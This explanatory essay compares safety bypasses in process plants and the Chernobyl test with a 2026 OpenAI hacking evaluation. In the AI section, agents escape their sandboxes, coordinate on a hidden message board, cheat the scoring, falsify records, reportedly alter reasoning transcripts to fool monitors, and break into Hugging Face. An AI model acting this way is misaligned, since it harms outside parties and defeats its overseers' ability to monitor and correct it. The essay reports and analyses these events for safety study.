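# Test runs with relaxed protections: how high-risk systems are tested safely, and what this means for advanced AI

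## What these runs are and why protections are relaxed

A non-routine run is a planned operation of a hazardous system outside its normal service. Examples include the first start of a new chemical plant, the restart of a reactor after maintenance, a check on an alarm, and an experiment at conditions that operators ordinarily avoid. Such a run often requires the people in charge to relax some of the system's protections, meaning the automatic devices, procedures, barriers and people that prevent, detect or limit harm. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do something similar when they test a new model without some of the public version's safeguards to find out how dangerous its abilities are.

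### A tank and its trip

A petrol storage tank shows how the engineering terms relate to each other. The figures below come from a worked example in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), guidance that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published after a major fuel depot fire.

The tank is 20 metres high and holds 10,000 cubic metres, so each metre of height holds 500 cubic metres. A pipeline fills it at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, or 20 a minute. For setting the alarms, HSE treats the top of the wall as the point where petrol spills. An alarm sounds in the control room when the level reaches 19.72 metres. If the level reaches 19.92 metres, a second device, called a high-level trip, stops the flow automatically.

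Both heights depend on how long it takes to stop the flow. HSE allows two minutes for the trip, including the time to close another valve from the control room if the first action fails. In that time, 40 cubic metres flow in and the level rises by 0.08 metres, so the trip must be at least that far below the rim. HSE allows five minutes for the alarm, because a person must notice it, work out what is wrong and act. That adds another 100 cubic metres, or 0.2 metres.

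Operating limits are the range of conditions within which engineers have shown the system to be safe. In its general guidance on control systems, HSE distinguishes normal operating limits from the wider safe operating limits. Everyday controls keep the process within the normal limits, and trips stop it from exceeding the safe limits. For the tank, the normal limit is a fill level somewhat below the alarm, and the safe limit is the rim.

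HSE uses "interlock" only for devices that block a dangerous action, such as one that holds the inlet valve shut when the tank is already full. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary also counts protective responses triggered by an out-of-limit condition, including trips. The broader definition is more useful for non-routine runs because people disable both kinds of device for the same reasons.

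A bypass is the deliberate, temporary disabling of an interlock or alarm. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, uses the word for any action or facility that prevents all or part of such a system from working. On the tank, a technician could wire across the trip's sensor so that the control logic always receives a normal reading and the inlet valve stays open whatever the level. HSE advises against any override while a tank is filling. If a site considers one necessary, it should assess the risk beforehand, set a time limit and have an authorised person sign for it.

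A temporary protection, called a compensating measure, must also stand in for a bypassed safety device. The standard, as quoted by Schneider Electric, a manufacturer of safety systems, lets a plant keep running during the bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that such measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. For the tank, this might be a worker who measures the level by hand every few minutes and has a radio link to a colleague at the valve.

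With the trip off and petrol arriving at the full rate, the tank overflows seven minutes after the alarm sounds, so the worker standing in for the trip has to act within that time. HSE's guidance on control systems puts the typical chance that an operator fails to take the correct action at one in ten, or one in a hundred where the designers have taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. A worker may therefore be an adequate substitute for a modestly reliable trip, but not for a very reliable one. The substitute adds almost no protection if it depends on the same operator and gauge as the existing alarm.

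### Four occasions for switching protection off

Commissioning is the first operation of new or altered equipment, and the protective devices are new as well. Under the IEC standard, a safety system is installed and commissioned before engineers validate it, which means confirming that the finished system meets its specification. People therefore work for a while with unproven devices. An uncalibrated level sensor may read full when the tank is half empty and repeatedly shut the valve, and the crew cannot finish the first fill until they hold the trip off and correct the sensor. Prudent owners use water for the first fill.

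Some interlocks must be bypassed to restart equipment after a shutdown. Many pumps, for example, have an interlock that stops them when the flow drops too low, because running dry can damage them. The flow is zero before the pump starts, so an active interlock would prevent it from ever starting. AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* gives the low-flow pump safeguard as an example of a bypass at start-up. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, also uses start-up as its example of a transient condition in which an override keeps the safety system from acting. Its definition allows for either automatic or manual reinstatement. A timer can restore the pump's interlock once liquid is moving, whereas manual reinstatement depends on somebody remembering to do it.

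Engineers need to test the protection itself because a trip may sit idle for years, and a fault in it has no visible effect until the device has to work. They therefore carry out proof tests, which AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines as periodic tests to detect dangerous hidden failures. HSE wants the test to run from end to end where practicable, with real liquid at the sensor and real movement of the valve. Technicians either raise the level to the trip point on purpose or simulate a high level. When they test one part alone, they may have to disconnect the rest to avoid shutting down the site. While they work, the device may be unable to respond to a genuine overfill.

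The device may also stay disabled after the test. In December 2005 petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' account of the causes, traces the overflow to two failures. The tank's gauge had stuck, so the three alarms that relied on it did not sound. The independent high-level switch did not work either. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the maintenance contractor's staff apparently took the padlock for an anti-tamper device and installed the switch without it. After periodic tests the lever was left unsecured, either in the inoperable position or free to fall into it. More than 250,000 litres escaped and the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people. The tank was in ordinary service that night, and nobody at the site knew that the earlier tests had disabled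 its last protection.

An experiment outside normal conditions conflicts most directly with protection, because the interlocks exist to prevent the conditions that the experimenters want to study. HSE expects a tank like the one above to leak first through a roof fitting, and sets the limit at the top of the wall partly to add margin. An engineer who wanted to find the true spill level would have to fill the tank past 19.92 metres, but the trip would end the experiment before it produced a result. The test during which the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 was an experiment of this kind.

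### The counterpart in AI testing

The AI models in these runs produce text and computer code in response to instructions. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes one called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In a test like this, the model usually works as an agent, which means the developers give it tools, such as a command line, a programming language and perhaps a web browser, and leave it to carry out a task over many steps.

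The agent does this inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from other systems and the internet. Few useful sandboxes are completely sealed. Some of OpenAI's test tasks required outside software packages, so the company ran an internal server, which the agents could reach, to fetch and store them. OpenAI describes its network controls as a balance between security and usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

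The public version of a model has further protections. Developers train the model to refuse some requests. A classifier is a separate filter that examines requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second model reads this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to get around the sandbox. This works only if the text is an accurate record of the model's reasoning. Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI told reporters that agents in one recent incident had tried to cover their tracks and modify their reasoning transcripts (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

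In the tank comparison, a classifier corresponds to an interlock, and the sandbox resembles the retaining wall that catches spilled fuel. Refusals have no close equivalent because they are part of the tested system's behaviour. Weakening them therefore changes the system as well as its surroundings.

Capability evaluations come closest to the experiment outside normal conditions. Developers also test the safeguards themselves by trying to get a dangerous request past a classifier, which corresponds to a proof test. The classifier has to be on for this test, but off when developers evaluate what the model could do without it.

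### Why a test with every safeguard on understates the danger

OpenAI (2026) estimates what it calls maximal cyber capabilities by testing models without the classifiers that guard its public products. The models in its July 2026 evaluation, which ended in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, were also less likely to refuse requests related to hacking. OpenAI says it does this to measure the models' underlying ability and then design safeguards to match it.

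The case for relaxing protections is that when a model fails a task with all its safeguards on, the tester cannot tell whether it was unable to do the task or a safeguard stopped it. Suppose a test has 100 hacking tasks. Refusals and classifiers stop the model on 60 of them, and it solves 30 of the remaining 40, for a score of 30 per cent. With the safeguards off, the model might solve anywhere from none to all of the 60 blocked tasks, so its real ability lies between 30 and 90 per cent. More generally, if the model gets to attempt a share *a* of the tasks and solves a share *p* of those, the measured score is *a* × *p* and its true score may be higher by up to 1 − *a*. This uncertainty grows as the safeguards block more tasks.

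Safeguards can fail. Users find wordings that get past refusals, and a thief who copied the model could run it without the developer's filters. A developer who knows only how the model scores with safeguards on cannot judge how much harm such a failure would cause, or how strong the filters need to be. Similarly, an engineer who sizes the wall around a fuel tank needs to know how much petrol the tank holds, even if the automatic shutoff has never failed.

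However, this argument only justifies removing protections that change the test result, such as refusals and classifiers. A monitor that reads the agent's actions and alerts staff doesn't affect the score unless someone stops the run. Developers have nonetheless removed both kinds of protection. According to Gioino, Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the public versions' safety monitoring and classifiers when they broke into three companies during testing. Alan Chan, also of GovAI, called running with cyber safeguards off "potentially a factor" in the recent incidents, though he didn't refer to a particular case.

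### What else changes when protection comes off

When a bypass removes a known device, two less visible changes tend to come with it. The state of the system is less certain, because the equipment is new, has been standing idle or is operating where nobody has taken measurements before. The people are also less practised, because they do this work rarely or are doing it for the first time. HSE makes the related point that an operator on a well-run site may never have seen a particular alarm, and may not know how to respond unless training or drills have covered it.

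A rough calculation for the tank shows why the combination matters more than the bypass alone. Suppose an error sets off an overfill in one filling out of 100, the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in ten. If these failures are independent, the tank overflows once in 10,000 fillings. With the trip bypassed and nothing else changed, it overflows once in 1,000. Now suppose a doubtful gauge and an unfamiliar crew triple both remaining chances, to three in 100 and three in ten. The tank then overflows nine times in 1,000 fillings, which is 90 times the original risk. The bypass accounts for a factor of ten and the other two changes for a factor of nine. The tripling is an illustrative assumption. An analysis of a real site would need its own figures and would have to account for any single cause, such as a stuck gauge, that could defeat several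 protections at once.

Developers run a capability evaluation on an AI model because they do not yet know what it can do, so they also do not know how strong the sandbox has to be. They run evaluations often, and OpenAI described the July run as routine testing. Its staff were used to starting such tests but had far less experience with an agent that escaped from one.

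## Two test runs followed from plan to accident

### The plan for the turbine test

The test that destroyed the Chernobyl reactor in April 1986 also repeated earlier work. Staff at the nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, wanted to check an emergency source of electricity for their fourth reactor. The reactor exploded less than a minute after they began the test.

The test was meant to make the plant safer. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so electric pumps must keep water moving through it. If the station lost its normal power supply, diesel generators would take over, but only after a delay. The designers proposed to cover the delay with the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after operators shut off its steam. Its generator could power the pumps as the turbine slowed down.

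The main source for what happened is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its annexes include the findings of a Soviet state commission under N. A. Shteynberg, which studied the plant's records. According to the commission, the design relied on the slowing turbine to power pumps for emergency cooling, so the plant should have tested this before commercial operation. Unit 4 went into service in December 1983 without the test.

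Engineers had first tried the idea on the neighbouring Unit 3 in 1982. The generator could not supply a suitable current for long enough, and they concluded that its regulating system needed improvement. They repeated the test with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. From 1984 the test programme required operators to disconnect the emergency core cooling system, which supplies water to the reactor if the normal cooling circuit fails. From 1985 the slowing turbine had to drive two main pumps on each side of the reactor instead of one.

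The planners treated the test as an electrical matter. The commission disagreed because the test changed the power supply to essential equipment and interfered with the protection system. It thought the reactor's designers, its scientific managers and the regulator should all have approved the programme, though the rules of the time did not require the plant's managers to ask them. The commission blamed the planners' ignorance of how the reactor would behave under the planned conditions, and found nothing wrong with the idea of the test.

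### A reactor that was hard to control at low power

Water flows up through this type of reactor, called an RBMK, and partly boils. Water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, and steam absorbs far fewer. More steam can therefore increase the power, which makes more steam. Engineers measure this effect with the void coefficient, which is the change in reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow) divided by the change in the share of steam.

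Studies after the accident put the coefficient at 0.00020 to 0.00025 for each percentage point of steam, in a core that had reached its usual mix of new and used fuel. Turning all the water to steam would add 0.020 to 0.025, which is four to five times a threshold called β, the share of neutrons that emerge with a delay after an atom splits. Below β, the reaction depends on these late neutrons, so power changes slowly enough to control, but above it power can multiply within a fraction of a second. An increase of 20 to 25 percentage points in steam would therefore cross the threshold if nothing else changed. Other effects outweighed that of the steam in normal operation, but not on the night of the test.

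The control rods also had a defect. Each rod had a section that absorbed neutrons and a length of graphite below it. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water underneath. As the rod went back in, the graphite pushed out that water before the absorbing section arrived. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, an emergency shutdown could begin by raising the power in the bottom of the core, and the rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

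Engineers identified this effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and said he would correct it, but he made no changes. According to the IAEA, many people believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

One operating limit, a minimum operating reactivity margin of 15 rods, gave some protection against both problems. The margin is the absorbing power that the operators have inserted in the core, expressed as a number of standard rods. When it is low, most rods are far out, where they cannot reduce the power quickly, and the steam effect is also stronger. Operators knew the limit but thought it was meant to help them keep the power even across the core. No interlock enforced the limit, and the computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to do so.

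### From the grid's request to the explosion

Unit 4 was due to shut down for maintenance on 25 April, and the test was planned for just before the shutdown. Operators began to reduce power at 01:06 that day, with a margin of 31 rods. By 03:47 the reactor was at half power, 1,600 megawatts of heat. At low power a reactor accumulates xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, and operators have to withdraw rods to compensate. By 07:10 the margin had fallen to 13.2 rods, already below the limit.

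At 14:00 the operators disconnected the emergency core cooling system, as the programme required. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the planners wanted to prevent it from starting when it wasn't needed. In the same hour the controller of the Kiev power grid asked the station to postpone the test. The reactor stayed at half power until 23:10, and the operators left the emergency cooling off throughout.

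When they resumed, the margin had recovered to 26 rods. Soon after midnight the power was 720 megawatts, close to the 700 planned for the test. It kept falling, and at 00:28, when it was about 500, an operator switched from one automatic control system to another. The power then dropped to 30 megawatts, about 4 per cent of the intended level. The first international account blamed the operator. The Soviet commission could not establish a cause, and Anatoly Dyatlov, the station's deputy chief engineer for operations, said the control system had not worked properly.

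The staff could have abandoned the test at this point and shut the unit down for its maintenance. Instead they raised the power again, and by 01:03 had steadied it at 200 megawatts. Xenon had built up during the hours at half power and the collapse afterwards, and it kept them from going higher. They decided to run the test at less than a third of the planned power. The advisory group writes that the staff "did not stop and think" and changed the test conditions on the spot.

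Operators started one more pump at 01:03 and another at 01:07, bringing the number running to eight. The extra flow left little steam in the core, and the water entering it was close to boiling. Any loss of flow or increase in power would now produce steam quickly. At 01:22:30 the plant's computer stored a set of readings from which specialists later calculated that the margin was eight rods. The advisory group thinks the operator probably did not know this.

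The test began at 01:23:04, when the operators shut off steam to the turbine. Four of the eight pumps slowed with the turbine, and the share of steam in the core grew. Thirty-six seconds later, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button and the rods began to descend. After three more seconds, the instruments recorded a power above 530 megawatts and rising fast. Six seconds after that, a signal indicated that a fuel channel had burst. The IAEA does not claim to know what started the surge. The growing share of steam probably contributed, and the IAEA judges that inserting the fully withdrawn rods was probably decisive.

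### Which of the bypasses mattered

The first international account had listed three protections that operators disabled. The IAEA went back over each of them in 1992.

| Protection | What the operators did | The 1992 finding |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Disconnected it for about 11 hours, with the chief engineer's approval | Did not affect the accident, though the long wait without it showed a poor safety culture |
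| Automatic shutdown when both turbines stop | Blocked it at 00:43, as procedures required at low power | Would not have saved the reactor, and might have destroyed it slightly sooner |
| Automatic shutdown on low water level in the steam drums | Failed to reset the level, a technical breach of procedure | A lower setting stayed active throughout, so the omission made no difference |

The rod defect explains the result for the turbine trip. If the trip had been active, the rods would have started moving down at 01:23:04 instead of 01:23:40, from much the same positions and with the same graphite below them.

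So none of the listed bypasses caused the explosion. The emergency shutdown failed, although nobody had bypassed it, because the operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods. No device stopped them or warned them of the danger. A list of disabled interlocks would not have included this weakness, which was the most serious in the plant that night.

### How the blame moved from the operators to the design

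The 1992 report corrected an earlier one by the same advisory group. IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1, followed a meeting in Vienna four months after the explosion, and Soviet experts helped prepare it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, these experts stressed flagrant violations of the safety regulations by the staff. The Soviet delegation did not mention the defect in the rods. The advisory group could not check the plant's rules itself, and warned in 1986 that some details would probably turn out to be wrong.

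Several claims that the operators had broken rules were later corrected. INSAG-1 had stated that the rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts, based on what Soviet experts told the group in Vienna. No such rule existed, although the group thought there should have been one. Disconnecting the emergency cooling was allowed with approval, and no document forbade the use of eight pumps, though the flow through some of them was too high. The Soviet commission also noted that within six weeks the designers had announced changes, including a minimum margin of 30 rods and a new limit on how far operators could withdraw them. The commission believed that the designers had understood the reactor's dangers all along, and that the changes were inconsistent with blaming staff error alone.

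The IAEA now put more weight on the reactor's physical behaviour, the design of its rods and the lack of independent review. It did not clear the operators, who had broken the limit on the margin. The group criticised them most strongly for changing the test without approval when they knew that the plant was far from its intended condition. Both findings fit the evidence, since the staff made a bad decision but nobody had explained the reactor's worst feature to them.

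Dyatlov, who oversaw the test and went to prison for it, rejected even the revised version. His *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995) disputes the claim that the high flow had brought the water close to boiling at the inlet and so made the reactor unstable. He had a personal interest in the answer. If he was right, the case against running eight pumps is weaker, but the rod defect and the low margin remain.

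### OpenAI's evaluation: the first signs

The accident at OpenAI took much longer to develop. The break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, happened in July 2026, but the behaviour that led to it had appeared in the spring, while new models were being trained. Most of what outsiders know about these events comes from OpenAI's own technical report.

The agents worked in separate sandboxes, many without internet access, but they shared a login for the internal server that supplied software packages. The first known case of an agent writing a file to this server was on 20 April. On 8 May, another agent could not open documents it needed for a spreadsheet task. It tried to reach them through the server and failed.

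Four days later, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. On 13 May, other agents found notes like this and added their own. The notes became a message board between agents that were supposed to be working alone. The shared login let them read and write files, so they didn't need to break into anything to use it.

By 26 May, agents had exploited a weakness in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not report that anyone stopped the work as a result. The research model that later led the attack went through part of its training while the board and the route to the internet were open.

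### The alert, the repair and the restart

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator rights on the package server. The next day a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. The people who investigated traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the server both as a message board and as a way into other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

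The agents therefore carried on for another week. They installed their own programs on the server, and late on 4 July their heavy use made it unavailable. Responders investigating on 5 July found an account the agents had created and other signs that someone had taken full control of the server. They shut it down, kept a copy of its contents and cancelled the agents' credentials.

Over that day and the next, OpenAI set up a new server, removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the weak points it had found and limited the requests agents could make. It also told the software's manufacturer about the flaw. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. These measures dealt with the known ways of attacking the server, but not with the fact that agents were looking for such ways and sharing what they found.

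The hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are in UTC), agents reached a public website through the rebuilt server, which had been running for about 47 hours. By that afternoon they had a new message board. On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, was stopped by a network block, and then got past it through another weakness in the server that OpenAI had not known about.

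### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did next. METR evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, as well as the main message board.

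OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them found the board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through a given weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Many of the agents on the board had tasks that could not be solved as set, and they looked for a way to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same review, reports that within four hours they had a cheat for every task, which they found by working out how the test generated its flags.

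Their written reasoning shows that they went further because they expected the scoring program to read the record of each run and reject any flag that an agent had not obtained in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the cheat would have worked. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round the check they expected. Some tried to replace the programs they had to attack, and others tried to falsify their own records. About 7 per cent of the records contained faked results, all of them small trials.

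The attack on Hugging Face came out of this effort. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for the site on the public internet and posted them to the board. On 11 July agents extracted internal data from the company's servers, and that afternoon they ran their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from control of one process to administrator access across several groups of machines. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories. METR estimates that 700 agents took part.

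The two accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the answers to the test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no proper solution. METR's account is better supported, because its investigators traced messages on the board to the agents that wrote them and read the agents' reasoning alongside. However, the investigators relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to sort the material, and they caught it making mistakes. A version of that model had also played a small part in the attack, though the internal research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved.

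### Why it took until 20 July to stop

The attack ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. The company announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data.

The evaluations were still running on 19 July. At 12:03 that day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems, where agents were again taking control of the package server. Staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored passwords and keys. By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked all new runs of the evaluation.

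On the same day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that two of the credentials matched ones it had already replaced after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed the connection on 21 July and stopped all use of the research model on 25 July. It had discovered its part in the attack a week after the attack ended, and only because agents had also attacked its own infrastructure.

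### The two runs side by side

Both runs left their plan well before the accident, and in both the people in charge could see that something had gone wrong.

| | Chernobyl, 1986 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To see whether a slowing turbine could power cooling pumps | To measure how well models can attack software |
| Earlier warnings | The rod defect found at Ignalina in 1983 | The message board and internet access in May, and the alert of 27 June |
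| How staff classed the problem | An electrical test | Routine testing, then a compromised server |
| Protections off by choice | Emergency cooling and one automatic shutdown | Classifiers and some of the models' refusals |
| Departure from the plan | 200 megawatts instead of 700 | Agents in contact with each other and in control of a server |
| Decision to go on | Test begun 20 minutes after the power steadied | Evaluations resumed two days after staff found the compromise |
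| What the decision-makers did not know | The current margin and the danger of the rods | The existence and importance of the message board |
| How it ended | The operator pressed the shutdown button and the reactor exploded | Staff stopped the runs six days after the attack had ended |

The two test runs are most alike in the decisions to continue. The operators at Chernobyl got the power to hold steady, and the engineers at OpenAI got the server working again. Both groups took this as good enough, though neither had established why the problem had appeared.

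How they classified the work also narrowed what they looked for. Engineers who thought of the turbine test as electrical had no reason to ask how the reactor would respond at low power. A security team that sees a compromised server will look for the hole and close it, which is sound practice after most break-ins. But here the intruders were part of the company's own test and were about to start again.

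The comparison fails because OpenAI had much more time to respond. At Chernobyl, 36 seconds passed between the start of the test and the attempt to stop it, and nobody could have worked out the danger in that interval. OpenAI had two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the attack, enough time for its staff to hold meetings, ask for advice and read the message board.

Shutting down the reactor at Chernobyl probably made the surge worse, whereas nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that ending the evaluation on 27 June or 5 July would have done any harm beyond the loss of some test results.

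The disabled devices at Chernobyl turned out to be irrelevant to the accident, but the missing classifiers at OpenAI may well have mattered. METR thinks they would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not investigate this.

The most fundamental difference is that the AI agents, unlike a reactor, looked for ways around repairs. Correcting the rods in 1983 would have removed the reactor's defect. When OpenAI closed several routes in July, agents soon found others. On 19 July, agents running a different model recovered administrator access using material left on the server from the earlier attack. Engineers can test a reactor repair against known physics, but a sandbox repair has to hold against agents that are trying to get out.

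The harm at Chernobyl was also much greater. The explosion destroyed the reactor and released radioactive material. The agents took data and credentials, and neither company reported injuries or physical damage.

### Model behaviour, security or management?

OpenAI gives most space to the first two explanations. It calls the agents' conduct misaligned, meaning not what the developers intended, and attributes it to a rare combination of circumstances: impossible tasks, a model trained to be very persistent, and messages that drew agents away from their own work. OpenAI also found causes in training. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found the hidden copy and submitted it, and the training process rewarded this. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings in this way more often.

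That finding casts some doubt on the description of the incident as an outlier, because the habits had been growing for months, even if the circumstances were rare. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot. METR also found that agents joined in although they recognised in their own reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

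The security explanation is that the containment was too weak for these models. OpenAI accepts that its controls needed strengthening, and points out that the agents used previously unknown flaws. This is a weaker excuse than it seems, because the company was testing whether its models could find unknown flaws in software, and it had put shared software between them and the internet. After 5 July it also knew that agents had taken over that server.

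OpenAI says little about management. It concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals, and says that a separate review of how it handles such incidents is continuing. It doesn't say who approved the restart on 7 July or what they knew about the alert ten days earlier.

Even so, the published facts count most clearly against the decision to restart the evaluation. By then OpenAI's staff had evidence that agents in this evaluation had seized a server, and they could have kept it off until they understood how. That would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face the following week, whatever had caused the agents' behaviour. It would not have changed the model, which could have done something similar in another test. The model's behaviour is therefore a better explanation of the general danger than of this particular accident.

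METR's review was too limited to settle the matter. Its agreement with OpenAI restricted the review to what the agents did and thought between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the records came from 7 July onwards. The review did not cover the safeguards, OpenAI's response or the origins of the behaviour in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, though METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR proposed a broader approach in which independent researchers would trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

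Chernobyl is a reason to want an independent account. The first account of that accident relied on institutions that had a stake in its conclusions, and correcting it took six years and a second commission. OpenAI has been more open about its faults than the Soviet delegation was in Vienna, but it is still the only source for what its staff decided between 27 June and 7 July.

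## How often such runs go wrong, and why

Chernobyl and the break-in at Hugging Face show how a non-routine run can fail, but we can't tell from them how often such runs fail, because both were chosen for having failed. The oil and chemical industries have collected accident figures on this for decades. Their safety specialists often say that a plant is far more dangerous while it starts up or shuts down than while it runs steadily. They are probably right, but the figures they quote support the claim less strongly than they appear to.

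### Where the familiar figures come from

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates serious chemical accidents, has helped to spread two of the figures through its digest on startups and shutdowns. One is that accidents are five times more frequent during startup than during normal operation. The other is that half of all refining accidents happen during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

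The first figure comes from a 1995 book by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-sponsored body within AIChE. CCPS took it from the 1992 edition of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan's review of large property losses. *Analysis Shows Process Industry Accident Losses Rising* (Krembs and Connolly, 1990) reports that an earlier edition used data on the 150 largest losses over the 30 years to January 1989. If the 1992 edition followed the same method, "five times" describes the most expensive accidents of a period that began around 1960.

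The wording is also ambiguous. If CCPS meant the number of accidents, there would be five during startup for every one in normal operation, and none of the later collections comes close to that ratio. If it meant accidents per hour, the figure conflicts with another finding that CSB attributes to CCPS, that most accidents happen during startup even though plants spend little of their time starting up. For both to be true, a plant would have to spend about two months of every year starting up.

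CSB attributes the second figure to "a 2010 study of incidents in the refining industry", but the source is a magazine article about a method of hazard review, Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations*, by Scott Ostrowski and Kelly Keim of ExxonMobil. They took the number from an analysis that the consultant I. M. Duguid published in 1998. According to LNS Research's *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents*, Duguid used about 500 incidents, collected in 1996. A safety magazine later described the article as "a 2010 study led by ExxonMobil" (Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new 'Safety Digest'*), although the analysis was Duguid's and was 12 years older.

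CSB's summary also changes the meaning, because it doesn't mention that Ostrowski and Keim count emergencies and upsets as transient operations, along with planned startups and shutdowns. One of their examples of an abnormal operation is a loss of containment, meaning an escape of material from its pipe or vessel. That is usually the accident itself, so their definition could count almost any release as transient.

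Duguid (2008) had already published newer data, which LNS Research thought were not readily available. *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* used a database of 1,000 incidents and found that 45 per cent happened outside normal operation. The share was lowest for 1940 to 1969, at 37 per cent, and highest for the 1970s, at 50 per cent, with no steady trend. Yet in the same paper Duguid recommends telling operators that "over half" of incidents happen during shutdown, startup, maintenance and abnormal operations.

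*Necessity of Performing Hazard Evaluations (PHAs) of Non-normal Modes of Operation* (Bridges and Marshall, 2016) gives a higher figure. Citing a 1989 article by B. Rasmussen, it states that 60 to 75 per cent of major accidents in continuous processes between 1970 and 1989 happened in non-routine modes, mainly startup and maintenance on running equipment. It adds its own list of 47 major accidents from 1987 to 2010, 69 per cent of which happened in non-routine modes, and a poll of over 50 clients that produced a figure of 70 per cent. The poll is the weakest of the three, since it depends on what clients chose to report to a consultancy that sells reviews of these operations.

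Writers also cite Baybutt's 2016 analysis of 68 CSB investigations, but it does not give a comparable share. Primatech's *Causes of Process Safety Incidents*, a consultancy's summary of the analysis, lists abnormal and non-routine work among the top contributing issues. The issues appeared in 13 to 64 per cent of the accidents, with an average of five issues per accident. These percentages show how often a weakness contributed to an accident, not what the plant was doing at the time.

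### From a share of accidents to a rate

A share of accidents only shows that an operation is dangerous when compared with the time the plant spends on it. Suppose a plant has *N* accidents in *T* hours, and that non-routine operation accounts for a share *s* of the accidents and a share *t* of the hours. The accident rate in non-routine operation is then *sN*/*tT*, and the rate in normal operation is (1 − *s*)*N*/(1 − *t*)*T*. Dividing the first rate by the second removes *N* and *T*:

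rate ratio = (*s* / *t*) / ((1 − *s*) / (1 − *t*))

If half the accidents happen during non-routine operation, which takes up 5 per cent of the time, the ratio of the accident rates is (0.5 / 0.05) / (0.5 / 0.95), or 19, so an hour of non-routine operation is 19 times as likely to produce an accident as an hour of normal operation. If three quarters of the accidents happen in that 5 per cent, the ratio is 57. The ratio is 1 when non-routine operation's share of accidents equals its share of time.

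| Share of accidents in non-routine operation | Ratio at 1% of the time | Ratio at 5% | Ratio at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33 | 6.3 | 3 |
| 50% | 99 | 19 | 9 |
| 75% | 297 | 57 | 27 |

The result depends heavily on *t*, which nobody in this literature appears to have measured. Ostrowski and Keim put it at less than 10 per cent for a typical plant. Bridges and Marshall assume 5 per cent or less, and conclude that a major accident is 30 to 50 times more likely in the non-routine modes. But their 5 per cent covers only the time that continuous plants spend shut down. Accidents during maintenance on running equipment are counted in *s*, but the hours spent on that maintenance are left out of *t*, so the ratio is too high.

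Better figures may not exist. In Chemical Processing's *What Is the Best Way to Manage Transient Operations*, a specialist knew of nobody who logs general statistics on shutdowns or startups.

### How the definition and the choice of accidents change the answer

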